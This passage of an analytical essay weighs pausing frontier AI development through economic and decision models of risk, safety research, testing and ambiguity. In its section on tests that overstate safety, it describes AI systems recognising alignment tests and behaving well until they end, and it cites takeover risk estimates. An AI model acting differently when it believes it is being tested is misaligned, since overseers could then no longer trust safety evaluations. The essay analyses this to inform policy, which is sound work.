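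Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause if the risk falls by 10% or 20% a year during the pause. In most cases, it was best not to pause. The exceptions included a 5-year pause, which lowered the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause, which lowered it to 0.27%.

In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in these results. The code had searched for a local optimum, a length better than slightly shorter or longer ones, instead of the best length overall. Such a search can return no pause because the first few months do harm, even if several years would do good. With the corrected code, a pause is best in more cases, so the original results understate the argument for pausing.

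The model omits the medical benefits of AI, so it understates what would be lost by waiting. It also assumes that risk falls simply because time passes. Houlden points out that a pause would reduce risk only if it came with investment in safety research.

### Promising both safety and speed

Bostrom and Houlden calculate the best pause for a given speed of safety progress, but a government would have to choose its policy before it knew that speed. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what a government could promise without knowing it.

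In his model, a government must meet two limits. The first is a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe in any month. The second is a deadline for AI to reach each level of capability, so that a rival does not overtake. The deadline is 12 months, the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up after a US halt. A government can meet both limits only if safety research is productive. Otherwise, making AI safe enough will take longer than the deadline allows.

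The AI Futures Project gave these numbers "for the sake of example". In its example, the risk of an AI takeover is 75% if development runs at full speed and AI takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. Strict regulation would lower the risk to about 40%. If three companies each ran the group's suggested maximum risk of 1% a month, the combined risk over a year would be about 30%. The group contrasts this maximum with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour that US regulators allow for aircraft.

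In Gan's model, AI companies divide their computing power among customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. At full speed the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%, and total computing power doubles every six months. The monthly hazard is

(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both hazards grow as AI becomes more capable, and knowledge reduces them by the same proportion. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of the 18.

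Gan had no data on how much a month of safety research adds to S, so he worked it out from the AI Futures Project's two risk figures. A 75% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. He treated strict regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, and looked for the productivity of research that would bring the risk down to 40%. The answer was that each month removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Over 12 months this multiplies the hazard by 0.356:

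1.386 × 0.356 ≈ 0.493.

Waiting adds another 0.018, for a total of 0.511, which corresponds to a risk of 40%.

Gan then set a ceiling of 4.9% a month for the three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, the most capable system in the model would have a state hazard 57 times as high as that ceiling. Research would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If companies used all their computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so they would need at least 17.2 months. Full-speed development takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. Since

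17.2 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.57,

no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's estimate.

This is a minimum, because it leaves no computing power for developing AI. Gan also describes a policy that works if research is at least 69% as productive as he estimates. For the first 12 months, companies stop improving their systems and use all their computing power for safety research. Then they follow their original full-speed development schedule, one year late. By then they have four times as much computing power, so work that would have taken half of the total a year earlier takes only an eighth. They use the rest for safety research.

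At the 69% level, this policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. If research is as productive as Gan estimates, the risk falls to 2%. For levels between 57% and 69%, Gan has neither found a policy that works nor shown that none exists.

Customers would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise get from AI over five years, and they would get no service at all for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is only 13% because computing power grows so fast that most of the value comes in the later years. This policy is much harsher than an ordinary pause, since existing systems would not stay available to customers. The model also assumes that companies keep doubling their computing power every six months, which they would struggle to do without revenue.

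Better evidence about safety research would reduce the loss from keeping the promises. If a government knew that research was at least as productive as Gan estimates, companies could spend 7.5 months on safety instead of 12 and serve customers during the replay. The five-year loss would fall to 4.1%, although customers would still lose about half the value of the first two years. The remaining risk would be 8%.

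Gan's results depend heavily on how strict the ceiling is relative to the danger. He repeats the analysis with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5% and gets the same 57% and 69%, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the full-speed risk were 10% and the ceiling stayed at 4.9% a month, the final hazard would be only about four times the ceiling, and the 57% minimum would fall to roughly 21%.

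### Early or late?

Gan's model can also test Bostrom's preference for a late pause. The benefit of pausing for one more month is approximately

knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still.

This resembles the basic timing condition, except that the harm from waiting comes from the AI that already exists. At the start of the 18 months that harm is small, and a month's pause lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117. The benefit shrinks as AI becomes more capable. After month 15.9, a pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good, because the existing AI is by then dangerous and little later danger is left to prevent.

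The table shows the best time to start a 12-month pause in which companies switch from capability research to safety research. The full-speed risk is 75% in every row.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | Immediately | 15% | 15% |
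| Three times as high | All | Immediately | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A late pause is clearly better only if research becomes more productive and much of the earlier knowledge goes out of date. Even then, the better timing lowers the risk by only 3 percentage points, while pausing immediately lowers it by about 45. Someone unsure how close AI is to the dangerous stage should therefore risk pausing too early rather than too late.

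Bostrom and Gan disagree less than they seem to, because Gan's model covers only the period that starts when AI can do all software engineering. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates for that milestone between 2027 and 2030, so a pause that is immediate in the model could still be years away.

A strict ceiling on monthly risk leaves fewer options. Under the assumptions in the table's last row, a pause followed by the usual amount of safety research could not keep the risk below 4.9%, whenever it started. An immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months. With a 15% ceiling, a 12-month pause would work only if it started between months 13.5 and 15.8.

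### Would a year or two be enough?

Amodei expects an extra year or two to help a great deal because today's models give researchers so much to study. He compares alignment work in 2023 to trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is close to Bostrom's argument for a late pause. But if better models make research more productive, next year's models should be more useful still, which is a reason to wait. Amodei argues against waiting because he thinks AI is now advancing too quickly for safety work to keep up.

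Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI speeding up the research. The two views are partly compatible, since a high risk can still be substantial after a large reduction. The table uses Gan's model to show the risk after a pause at the start of the 18 months, with the usual 5% of computing power going to safety. It assumes the full-speed risk is 75% however productive the research is.

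| Productivity of safety research | No pause | One-year pause | Two-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's estimate | 75% | 40% | 18% |
| Half of that | 75% | 57% | 41% |
| A tenth of that | 75% | 72% | 69% |

If the top row is correct, Amodei is right that two years would make a great difference, and Lifland is right that they would not make the risk very small. If the bottom row is correct, two years would achieve little. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. As Gan writes, no one has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, and his own estimate is only the AI Futures Project's guesses in another form.

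Amodei points out that researchers have more to study, which is a good reason to expect faster progress than in 2023. But this does not show how much of the risk a year of work removes. Better results on alignment tests, like those of Anthropic's latest model, are also hard to convert into an estimate of how much the risk has fallen.

Amodei argues that the risk depends on people's choices. If so, the speed of safety progress does too, since companies can put more people and computing power into safety research. Gan assumes that extra computing power helps less and less. In his model, raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25% makes research about 1.6 times as fast, and raising it to 100% makes it 2.7 times as fast. If he is right, more money and chips can only partly make up for a shortage of time.

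If safety research produced nothing useful, slowing AI development could increase the danger, because people would spend longer with systems that are already hazardous. In Gan's scenario, limiting the computing power for capability research would then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring companies to use models 21 months old for their research would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra delay would come when AI is most dangerous.

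A government that fixes the length of a pause in advance knows how much delay it will cause, but not how much risk will remain. If it sets a risk ceiling instead, the delay depends on how well safety research goes. In Gan's scenario, companies that slow down just enough to stay under the ceiling finish 12 months late if that research is as productive as he estimates. At half that productivity, the delay is 25 months, and at a quarter it is 52.

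## What is a pause worth if more can be learned during it?

Safety research during a pause can make the next AI system less dangerous. It can also reveal how dangerous that system is, which is valuable even if the research doesn't change the system. A patient who waits two weeks for the result of a scan is no healthier afterwards, but can make a better decision about surgery.

### Keeping a choice open

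In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice between preserving a wild area, such as a redwood forest, and developing it. People who preserve the forest this year can still cut it down next year, but cutting it down is irreversible. If they expect to learn more about the forest's value in the meantime, preserving it has a benefit that a simple comparison of averages omits, because they can act on what they learn. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value".

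The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. He showed that a planner who replaces every uncertain benefit with its average, and ignores what might be learned later, will choose the irreversible option too often. Neither argument assumes that people dislike risk.

*Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), a textbook by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, illustrates the effect with a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal chance, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory now earns an average profit of $600, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises earns $773. An expected profit is therefore not enough to justify making an irreversible investment now if waiting is expected to earn more.

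The advantage of waiting disappears if the owner could sell the factory for what it cost, if the price will be just as uncertain next year, or if the owner would build at either price. Developing much more capable AI is like building the factory, since nobody can undo a catastrophe. Whether a pause is worthwhile then depends on what people give up for it and how much they learn from it.

### Three tests in the running example

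Suppose the probability of catastrophe in the running example is 20%. Advancing now is worth 150 × 0.8 = 120 and halting is worth 100, so without more evidence people should advance.

They could also pause first, giving up 4, while researchers test whether the planned system is dangerous. If they give up 1 for each year without stronger AI, as in the earlier fifty-year version of the example, the pause lasts four years. After the test, people either advance or halt.

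A perfect test would flag every dangerous system and no safe ones. People would advance in the 80% of cases where the system is safe and halt in the other 20%, so the pause would be worth

0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 100 − 4 = 136.

A more realistic test might flag 70% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. The probability of a flag is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. Dangerous systems account for 0.14 of this, so a flagged system is dangerous with probability 0.14 ÷ 0.22, or about 64%. That is well above the break-even probability of one in three, and people should halt. If the system passes, the probability of danger falls to about 8%, and they should advance. The pause is worth

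0.22 × 100 + 0.72 × 150 − 4 = 126,

where 0.72 is the probability that the system is safe and passes.

A weak test might flag 30% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones. A flag would raise the probability of danger from 20% to only 27%, so people should advance whatever the result. Pausing for this test would lose 4 without changing their decision, so the pause is worth only 116.

| Dangerous systems flagged | Safe systems flagged | Risk after a flag | Risk after a pass | Value of the pause |
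|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 136 |
| 70% | 10% | 64% | 8% | 126 |
| 30% | 20% | 27% | 18% | 116 |

The value of information is how much better people expect to do if they decide after seeing the evidence rather than before. Leaving aside the cost of the pause, this value is 20 for the perfect test, 10 for the realistic one and zero for the weak one.

When a test catches a dangerous system, people keep today's AI, worth 100, instead of losing everything. A false alarm loses them 50, because they keep today's AI and give up a success worth 150. With the realistic test, people gain an average of 0.2 × 0.7 × 100 = 14 from catches and lose an average of 0.8 × 0.1 × 50 = 4 to false alarms. With the weak test, they would gain 6 and lose 8, so they would do better to ignore it.

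### Who should pause?

The best choice also depends on the risk people start with. If the probability of catastrophe is p, a pause with the realistic test is worth

(0.7p + 0.1(1 − p)) × 100 + 0.9(1 − p) × 150 − 4 = 141 − 75p.

Advancing immediately is worth 150 − 150p and is the best option if p is below 12%. Halting is worth 100 and is best if p is above about 55%. Between those thresholds, pausing to test is best. Above 55%, a system could still turn out to be safe enough, but the benefit of testing is smaller than the loss from pausing.

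Without the test, someone who puts the risk at 15% would advance and someone who puts it at 50% would halt. Both do better by testing first. A one-year pause with the same test would cost only 1 and would be the best choice for anyone who puts the risk between 8% and 59%.

If the initial probability of danger is 5%, a typical answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, this test would be useless. A flag would raise the probability only to 27%, which is too low to justify a halt when success is valued at 150. If success is valued at only 110, the break-even probability is 9%, so a flag would justify a halt. The information is then worth 2.55, while the loss from a four-year pause is only 0.8.

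The weak test can change the decision only if the starting risk is between 25% and 36%. It improves the outcome by at most 3.3, so it isn't worth a loss of 4.

### When a test overstates safety

These calculations assume that people know how often the test is wrong. Suppose a test used to catch 70% of dangerous systems but now catches only 30%, because newer systems often recognise the test and behave well until it ends. It still flags 10% of safe systems. People who don't know about the change believe that a system that passes has an 8% chance of being dangerous, but the chance is actually 16%. They expect the pause to be worth 126, but it is worth 118, which is less than the value of advancing immediately.

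The worry is practical because Anthropic's latest model often considered that it might be in an alignment test. Researchers can deliberately train dangerous models and count how many a test catches, but those models may hide their behaviour less well than a system that became dangerous by accident.

Improving a test can therefore be a better use of a pause than running existing tests. In the example, raising the share of dangerous systems that the test catches from 30% to 70% is worth 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 8, twice the cost of the pause.

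### A policy instead of a date

Developers would probably run many tests while making the system safer. Bostrom models a decision-maker who has a system capable of superintelligence but does not know how dangerous it is. The risk of launching it could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. All seven seem equally likely at first, so the average is 50%.

The system takes a test each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, and its chance of failing equals its remaining risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. A pass lowers that average to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%.

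Such tests are good at identifying very risky systems but poor at distinguishing among the rest. If a system's risk stayed the same throughout, one with an 80% risk would pass five tests in a row about 3 times in 10,000. A system with a 20% risk would do so 33% of the time, and one with a 10% risk 59% of the time. Five passes would therefore almost rule out an 80% risk but leave considerable doubt about whether the risk was 20% or 10%.

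The model's solution is a policy that specifies what to do after every possible series of test results. The policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the average wait is short but greater than zero, and the policy usually leads to a launch within a year or two unless the system started out very risky.

Bostrom compares this policy with the best choice for someone who has the same initial doubts but no tests. Testing improves the expected outcome, sometimes by bringing the launch forward and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. The gains are small in percentage terms, partly because he assumes the tests are infrequent and insensitive. He adds that real tests could also show researchers what to work on.

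Since the tests follow safety progress, they become less frequent as research slows down. In Bostrom's four-phase scenario, the gap between tests grows from about two months in the first phase to nine months in the second and more than four years in the third. New evidence therefore almost stops arriving, which is another reason to end a pause once research slows down.

A pause can also reveal how productive safety research is. Unlike the regulator in Gan's model, a government free to revise its plans could extend the pause after the first year if research was reducing the risk quickly, and reconsider if it was not.

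Testing has no value if the results cannot affect what happens. A government that has promised to resume development on a fixed date, or never to resume it, gains nothing from a test result, however accurate. Bostrom makes a similar point about decision-makers who are unwilling to let the results change their plans.

### Learning by waiting

The examples above assume that people can learn while development is paused. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make a similar assumption about the use of AI. They model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster at some unknown time, and some industries that have switched by then will be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. People learn whether to expect a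 disaster equally fast however many industries have switched.

Their numerical example starts with a 20% probability that a disaster is coming, which is double a survey estimate of about 10% for existential risk, to include lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. When it does, half of the industries that have switched are stuck with the new technology, which does damage equal to one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is still coming has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

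The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the paper's formula implies that the first industry should switch after about 18 years and the last after about 40. If the difference is 1.8 points, the first should switch after about 9 years, but the last only after almost 60.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Also, when a technology grows quickly, much of its value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little. The result reverses for industries where the damage would be smaller than the output from the new technology.

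The model supports caution about using AI much better than it supports a halt to developing it. In it, the new technology keeps improving even while nobody uses it, so an industry that switches after 40 years gets 40 years of improvements at once. A halt to development would stop those improvements. The model also omits safeguards against misuse, and Acemoglu and Lensman say faster adoption could be best if such safeguards worked.

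### Learning by doing

The value of a pause depends heavily on whether evidence about harms can arrive without anyone using the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people discover harms only by using AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. His model has two periods, and the regulator chooses how widely AI is adopted in each.

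Suppose safe AI brings a benefit of 5 in each period, and harmful AI does net damage of 10. Adoption then breaks even when the probability of harm is one in three, as in the running example. A regulator who puts it at 40% expects to lose 1 by adopting AI everywhere in the first period:

0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.

But full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful. The regulator withdraws it if it is, and otherwise keeps it and gets 5 in the second period. The second period is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 on average, and the trial gains 2 overall. If both periods count equally, a trial is worthwhile when the probability of harm is below 50%.

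If the regulator cannot withdraw AI, it should often start with only part of the economy. At a 30% probability of harm, the best starting share is about 58%, which is large enough that any harm would probably show up but leaves the rest of the economy unaffected. A partial trial remains worthwhile up to a probability of about 38%, slightly above the point where adoption would break even without learning. The thresholds printed in Gans's January 2024 manuscript contain algebra errors, so these figures are calculated directly from the payoffs in his model.

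The table shows how the chance to learn changes adoption in the first period. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even if no more evidence were coming, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| How people learn | If they can withdraw AI | If they cannot withdraw AI |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less, some pessimists adopt more |
| By waiting and testing | No change | Optimists adopt less, pessimists do not change |

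Gans argues that laboratory tests can miss harms that depend on how people respond. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change people's behaviour once millions use it. He is mainly concerned with harms that people can observe and then try to correct, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument for faster adoption does not extend to extinction, because nobody would be left to use what adoption revealed.

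However, people may be able to learn about a very dangerous system by building a less dangerous one. Suppose that studying a weaker system would tell them as much about the planned system as the realistic test does. They would not have to pause, so they would save the 4, but the weaker system has its own probability r of causing a catastrophe. The expected value is

130 × (1 − r).

Building the weaker system beats the pause, which is worth 126, if r is below about 3%, and beats advancing immediately if r is below about 8%. If people would learn almost nothing by waiting, as with the weak test, building the weaker system is the best choice whenever r is below about 8%.

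The chance to learn from existing models is a good reason to advance in small steps, if each model is a reliable guide to the next. Developers learned something about AI agents from the Hugging Face breach because the agents existed and did little damage. But a much more capable model might behave well until it could do something its predecessors could not, in which case studying the weaker models would have given no warning.

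### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Frontier developers learn both by scaling up and by waiting, and they often know more than the government does. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns in both ways. In each period, the company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale it back down. It gains more from a success than society does, or suffers less from a failure. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how much the company's interests differ from society's.

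Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology itself, using only the evidence it has, and sets that as the maximum. It updates the limit when new evidence arrives. They prove that no alternative, including a tax, gives society a better worst-case guarantee. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace.

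A company that wants to go slower than the limit doesn't harm society. Suppose society should stop if the risk is above one in three, but the company, which keeps more of the gains, would stop only above 60%. If its own researchers find a 70% risk, it slows down voluntarily, and society benefits. If they find a 50% risk, the company continues, but no faster than the regulator would have chosen without that information.

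This differs from the economists' earlier advice in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), which combined a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experimentation. The later paper also allows for learning by waiting, and a limit that changes over time can use what people learn while they wait. Under this approach, a pause is a period in which the limit stays at its current level. Amodei's proposed waiting period would be adaptive only if regulators changed its length in response to evidence.

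The guarantee covers uncertainty about the company, but the regulator still has to estimate the danger. If that estimate is far too low, the limit will be too high. The model also includes only one company and no foreign rival, so it does not cover how a government should set the limit if another country might take the lead.

### Would people restart after a halt?

Option value favours halting development only if people can resume it later. If a halt were as permanent as a catastrophe, each choice would rule out the other, and the case for waiting would be much weaker.

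In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026), who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, argues that a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. People would have forever to restart, and they are unlikely to forget a technology as useful as AI is supposed to be. She compares those who worry about a permanent halt to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She thinks they trust the present generation too much and later ones too little, though she admits she may be missing something.

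In the running example, this risk matters, but it does not have to be zero. Suppose a pause with the realistic test turns into a permanent halt with probability z, whatever the test shows. The pause is then worth

(1 − z) × 130 + z × 100 − 4 = 126 − 30z,

which is better than advancing immediately if z is below 20%. With a perfect test, the limit is 40%. Someone who thinks that success would be worth far more than 150 would tolerate a much smaller chance of a permanent halt.

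Past pauses have had mixed results. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in December 2017, after writing new review rules. In 1976 California banned new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their most radioactive waste permanently. The ban was written as a pause with a clear condition for ending it, but by 2025 the federal government had not met that condition.

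In an online debate about pausing AI, one participant gave nuclear power as a reason never to pause. They argued that a regulator whose only job is to prevent harm gets no credit for benefits, so it has no reason to let the technology go ahead. This is a serious objection to an agency with unlimited discretion, but a weaker one to a pause that expires unless legislators vote to renew it.

Bostrom describes how a temporary pause could last indefinitely without anyone intending it. People often care far more about a cost they face now than about the same cost later, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, people could decide to wait a little longer. The pause could also keep being extended even if everyone weighed present and future costs consistently. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, they personally gain from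 waiting a few decades, and by then another group with the same interests has replaced them.

He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless one dominant developer or an international body controlled the timing.

Grace's argument is strongest against the fear that humanity will never build advanced AI. It is weaker for someone who takes the person-affecting view, because most people now alive would die before a sixty-year halt ended.

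### Money already invested

In the first few years of a halt, the money already invested in chips and data centres would make a restart more likely. Companies would still owe much of what they have promised to pay for computing power, and they would press governments to let them earn it back. The money already spent is a sunk cost, so it should not affect whether society restarts, but it would affect how hard companies lobbied.

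This pressure would fade. After about five years most of the chips would be obsolete, and many researchers would have moved to other work. A restart would then need new investment. By the same logic as in Dixit and Pindyck's factory example, investors who feared that the government might stop development again would have reason to wait until the rules seemed settled. Development could remain slow for years after the government lifted a ban.

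The restart itself could also be expensive. If it costs c in the running example, and people restart only when the system passes the test, the pause is worth 126 − 0.78c. This is still better than advancing immediately if c is below about 7.7.

Continuing development while waiting for more evidence may also gradually remove the option to stop. Each year adds investors, employees and customers who would lose from a halt, so a government that plans to halt if the evidence gets worse may find that it no longer can.

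### Does one pause make the next one easier?

Supporters of an early pause argue that it would make later ones more likely. Many people now doubt that governments could stop AI development at all. One successful pause would show that they can, and it would give officials practice.

Critics in the same online debate pointed to the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments gained practice with lockdowns but lockdowns also became unpopular. It isn't clear that people would accept them more readily next time. Others replied that stopping AI research would barely disturb most people's lives, because they could keep using existing systems. That seems right for a short pause, but a long one might be less popular if people came to believe it was keeping cures from them.

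The interruptions at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 provide some evidence that stopping and restarting is possible, but they were brief, and the companies were eager to resume. An agreement between the US and China would take much longer to negotiate, and neither country could be sure that the other would restart at the same time.

A pause's effect on later pauses can be a large part of its value. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some later system will be dangerous, and that pausing then would save the value of today's AI, which is 100. If a pause now raises the chance of that later pause from 50% to 60%, it adds 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2, half the value lost by pausing in the running example. If the pause instead causes a backlash that lowers the chance to 40%, its value falls by 2.

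Clear conditions for ending a pause would make a backlash less likely, because people could see what they were waiting for. Such conditions would also make it harder for a temporary pause to become permanent by default. California's experience suggests that researchers need to be able to meet the conditions, and that there should be a date on which legislators must decide again if nobody has met them.

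## How can one choose without a probability one trusts?

In the running example, someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% should advance, and someone who puts it at 30% should pause and test. Someone who trusts neither figure still has to choose. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) notes that decision science has no agreed method for dealing with uncertain catastrophes. Part of the disagreement is about whether it is reasonable to treat unknown odds differently from known ones.

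### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. Nobody knows the mix in the first urn. The second holds 50 of each colour. A player picks a colour and wins $100 for drawing a ball of that colour.

Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather draw from the second urn. If their choices reflect probabilities, they must think red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the first urn. That is impossible, because one of the two has to come up.

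Another version uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. The first choice makes sense only if red is more likely than black. The second makes sense only if black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, which means black is more likely than red. No set of probabilities fits both choices.

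The statistician Leonard Savage had argued that rational people always choose as if they assigned probabilities. Under one of his axioms, the sure-thing principle, an outcome should not affect a choice between two bets if both pay the same when it happens. A and B pay the same on yellow, and so do C and D, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. Ellsberg reports that many thoughtful people, including Savage, kept to their choices after he explained this.

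Ellsberg collected these answers informally, but later experiments found the same pattern, according to *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference*. Ellsberg attributed the pattern to ambiguity, which he expected to be high when information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. He gave the results of research and development as one example.

The experiment shows how people choose, but their choice could be a mistake. A player who can pick the colour could toss a coin to decide, which gives an exactly even chance of winning from the first urn, so the unknown mix does no harm. This does not work for frontier AI, because tossing a coin to choose between advancing and halting would leave a 50% chance of building the system even if it was dangerous.

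### Rules that need no probability

Suppose the planned system is either safe or dangerous, and nobody can say how likely each is. People can advance, halt, or pause for the test that flags 70% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. Each payoff for pausing is an average over the test's possible results, minus the 4 lost by waiting.

| Option | If safe | If dangerous | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Average, equal weights |
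|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 150 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 75 |
| Halt | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Pause and test | 141 | 66 | 66 | 34 | 103.5 |

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst payoff is highest, which here is the halt. The rule leaves out what people give up by halting, so the halt would still be the choice if success were worth a million.

The rule's ranking also depends on how an analyst describes the options. The 66 for the pause is an average, because the test misses 30% of dangerous systems. If the analyst lists each test result separately, the worst outcome of a pause is a catastrophe after four years of waiting. That is slightly worse than an immediate catastrophe, so the pause drops from second place to last.

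An option's regret is how much less it yields than the best option would have in the same situation. If the system is safe, a halt yields 50 less than advancing, so its regret is 50. If the system is dangerous, advancing yields 100 less than halting, so its regret is 100. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is the pause, at 34.

A third rule gives every possibility equal weight. It also favours the pause, which averages 103.5 against 100 for the halt. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls equal weights arbitrary, because someone who knows nothing about the probabilities has no reason to think they are equal. The result can also change with how the analyst divides up the possibilities. If "dangerous" is split into a system that escapes control and one that criminals misuse, and the three cases are weighted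 equally, the pause averages only 91 and the halt has the higher average.

Minimax regret has a similar weakness, because adding an option that nobody chooses can change the ranking of the others. Suppose people could also redesign the system from scratch, which would be worth 125 if the original design is dangerous and 80 if it is safe.

| Option | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
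|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 0 | 125 | 125 |
| Halt | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Pause and test | 9 | 59 | 59 |
| Redesign | 70 | 0 | 70 |

The halt now ranks above the pause, although neither has changed and the redesign itself ranks third. A lobbyist could exploit this by adding proposals that have no chance of adoption. Defenders of the rule can answer that a new option changes what people have to regret. But a government would have to agree on a complete list of options before it could use the rule, and critics of a halt or a pause often disagree about what belongs on that list.

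The rule can even favour deciding by the roll of a die, which few citizens would accept. If people halted on a 1 or 2 and otherwise paused to test, their average regret would be about 23 whether the system was safe or dangerous.

### Using a range of probabilities

People who don't trust any single estimate of the probability of catastrophe may still accept a range, such as 2% to 50%.

| Option | Expected value at 2% | Expected value at 50% |
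|---|---|---|
| Advance | 147 | 75 |
| Halt | 100 | 100 |
| Pause and test | 139.5 | 103.5 |

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility, a rule under which people work out each option's expected value at the least favourable probability in the range and choose the option with the highest result. This explains the bets on the three-colour urn. The share of black balls could be anywhere from zero to two thirds, so a bet on black might have no chance of winning, while a bet on red always has a one-third chance. A bet on black or yellow always has a two-thirds chance, while a bet on red or yellow might have only a one-third chance.

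In the running example, the least favourable probability is 50%, at which the pause has the highest value, 103.5. The main objection is that only the top of the range matters. Lowering the bottom from 2% to zero changes nothing, but raising the top from 50% to 60% reduces the pause's value to 96, below the halt's. The highest estimate that people are unwilling to dismiss therefore determines the choice, even if almost everyone thinks it is far too high.

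Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published a less extreme model in 2005, known as smooth ambiguity aversion. In it, people say how much confidence they have in each probability, and then give extra weight to the ones at which an option does badly. Suppose they are equally confident in 2% and 50%. Advancing is worth 147 or 75, for a plain average of 111. Someone who mildly dislikes ambiguity might use the geometric mean,

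√(147 × 75) = 105,

and someone who dislikes it more might use the harmonic mean, about 99. If the only alternative were a halt, worth 100, the second person would halt and the first would advance. Both prefer the pause, which is worth about 120 to one and 119 to the other.

This model needs more information than the problem supplies. Anyone who can divide their confidence evenly between 2% and 50% already has a probability, 26%. The model lets them be more cautious than that figure implies, but it doesn't help people who cannot say how confident they are in each estimate.

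Truman Bewley, another economist, suggested in 1986 that people may be unable to rank some options. One option is better than another only if its expected value is higher at every probability in the range. The pause is better than the halt by this standard. But advancing is better than pausing below 12% and worse above it, so those two can't be ranked. Bewley assumed that people stay with the status quo unless another option is better by this standard. They would therefore keep advancing if that is the status quo, but if the status quo is a halt, they would switch to the pause and stay there.

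### Which option is the status quo?

For frontier AI, it isn't obvious whether advancing or halting is the status quo. Advancing is the status quo in the sense that companies are already building stronger systems and will continue if governments do nothing. But advancing is also a change, because it would take AI beyond today's level. A company planning a training run ten times larger than any before could reasonably be required to justify it on those grounds.

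The law sets different defaults for different technologies. A new drug stays off the market until regulators approve it, while software usually goes on sale without anyone's permission. The Sanders–Casar bill would treat advanced AI more like a drug. Narayanan and Kapoor want the opposite default, under which the state must justify any restriction on freedom.

Bewley's model doesn't show which default is right. If the status quo is whatever people are already doing, a company can make its project the default by starting before anyone objects. Keeping the technology as it is would also block inventions that make people safer. The case for making "no stronger AI" the default therefore needs a separate reason, such as that nobody can undo a catastrophe.

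### The precautionary principle

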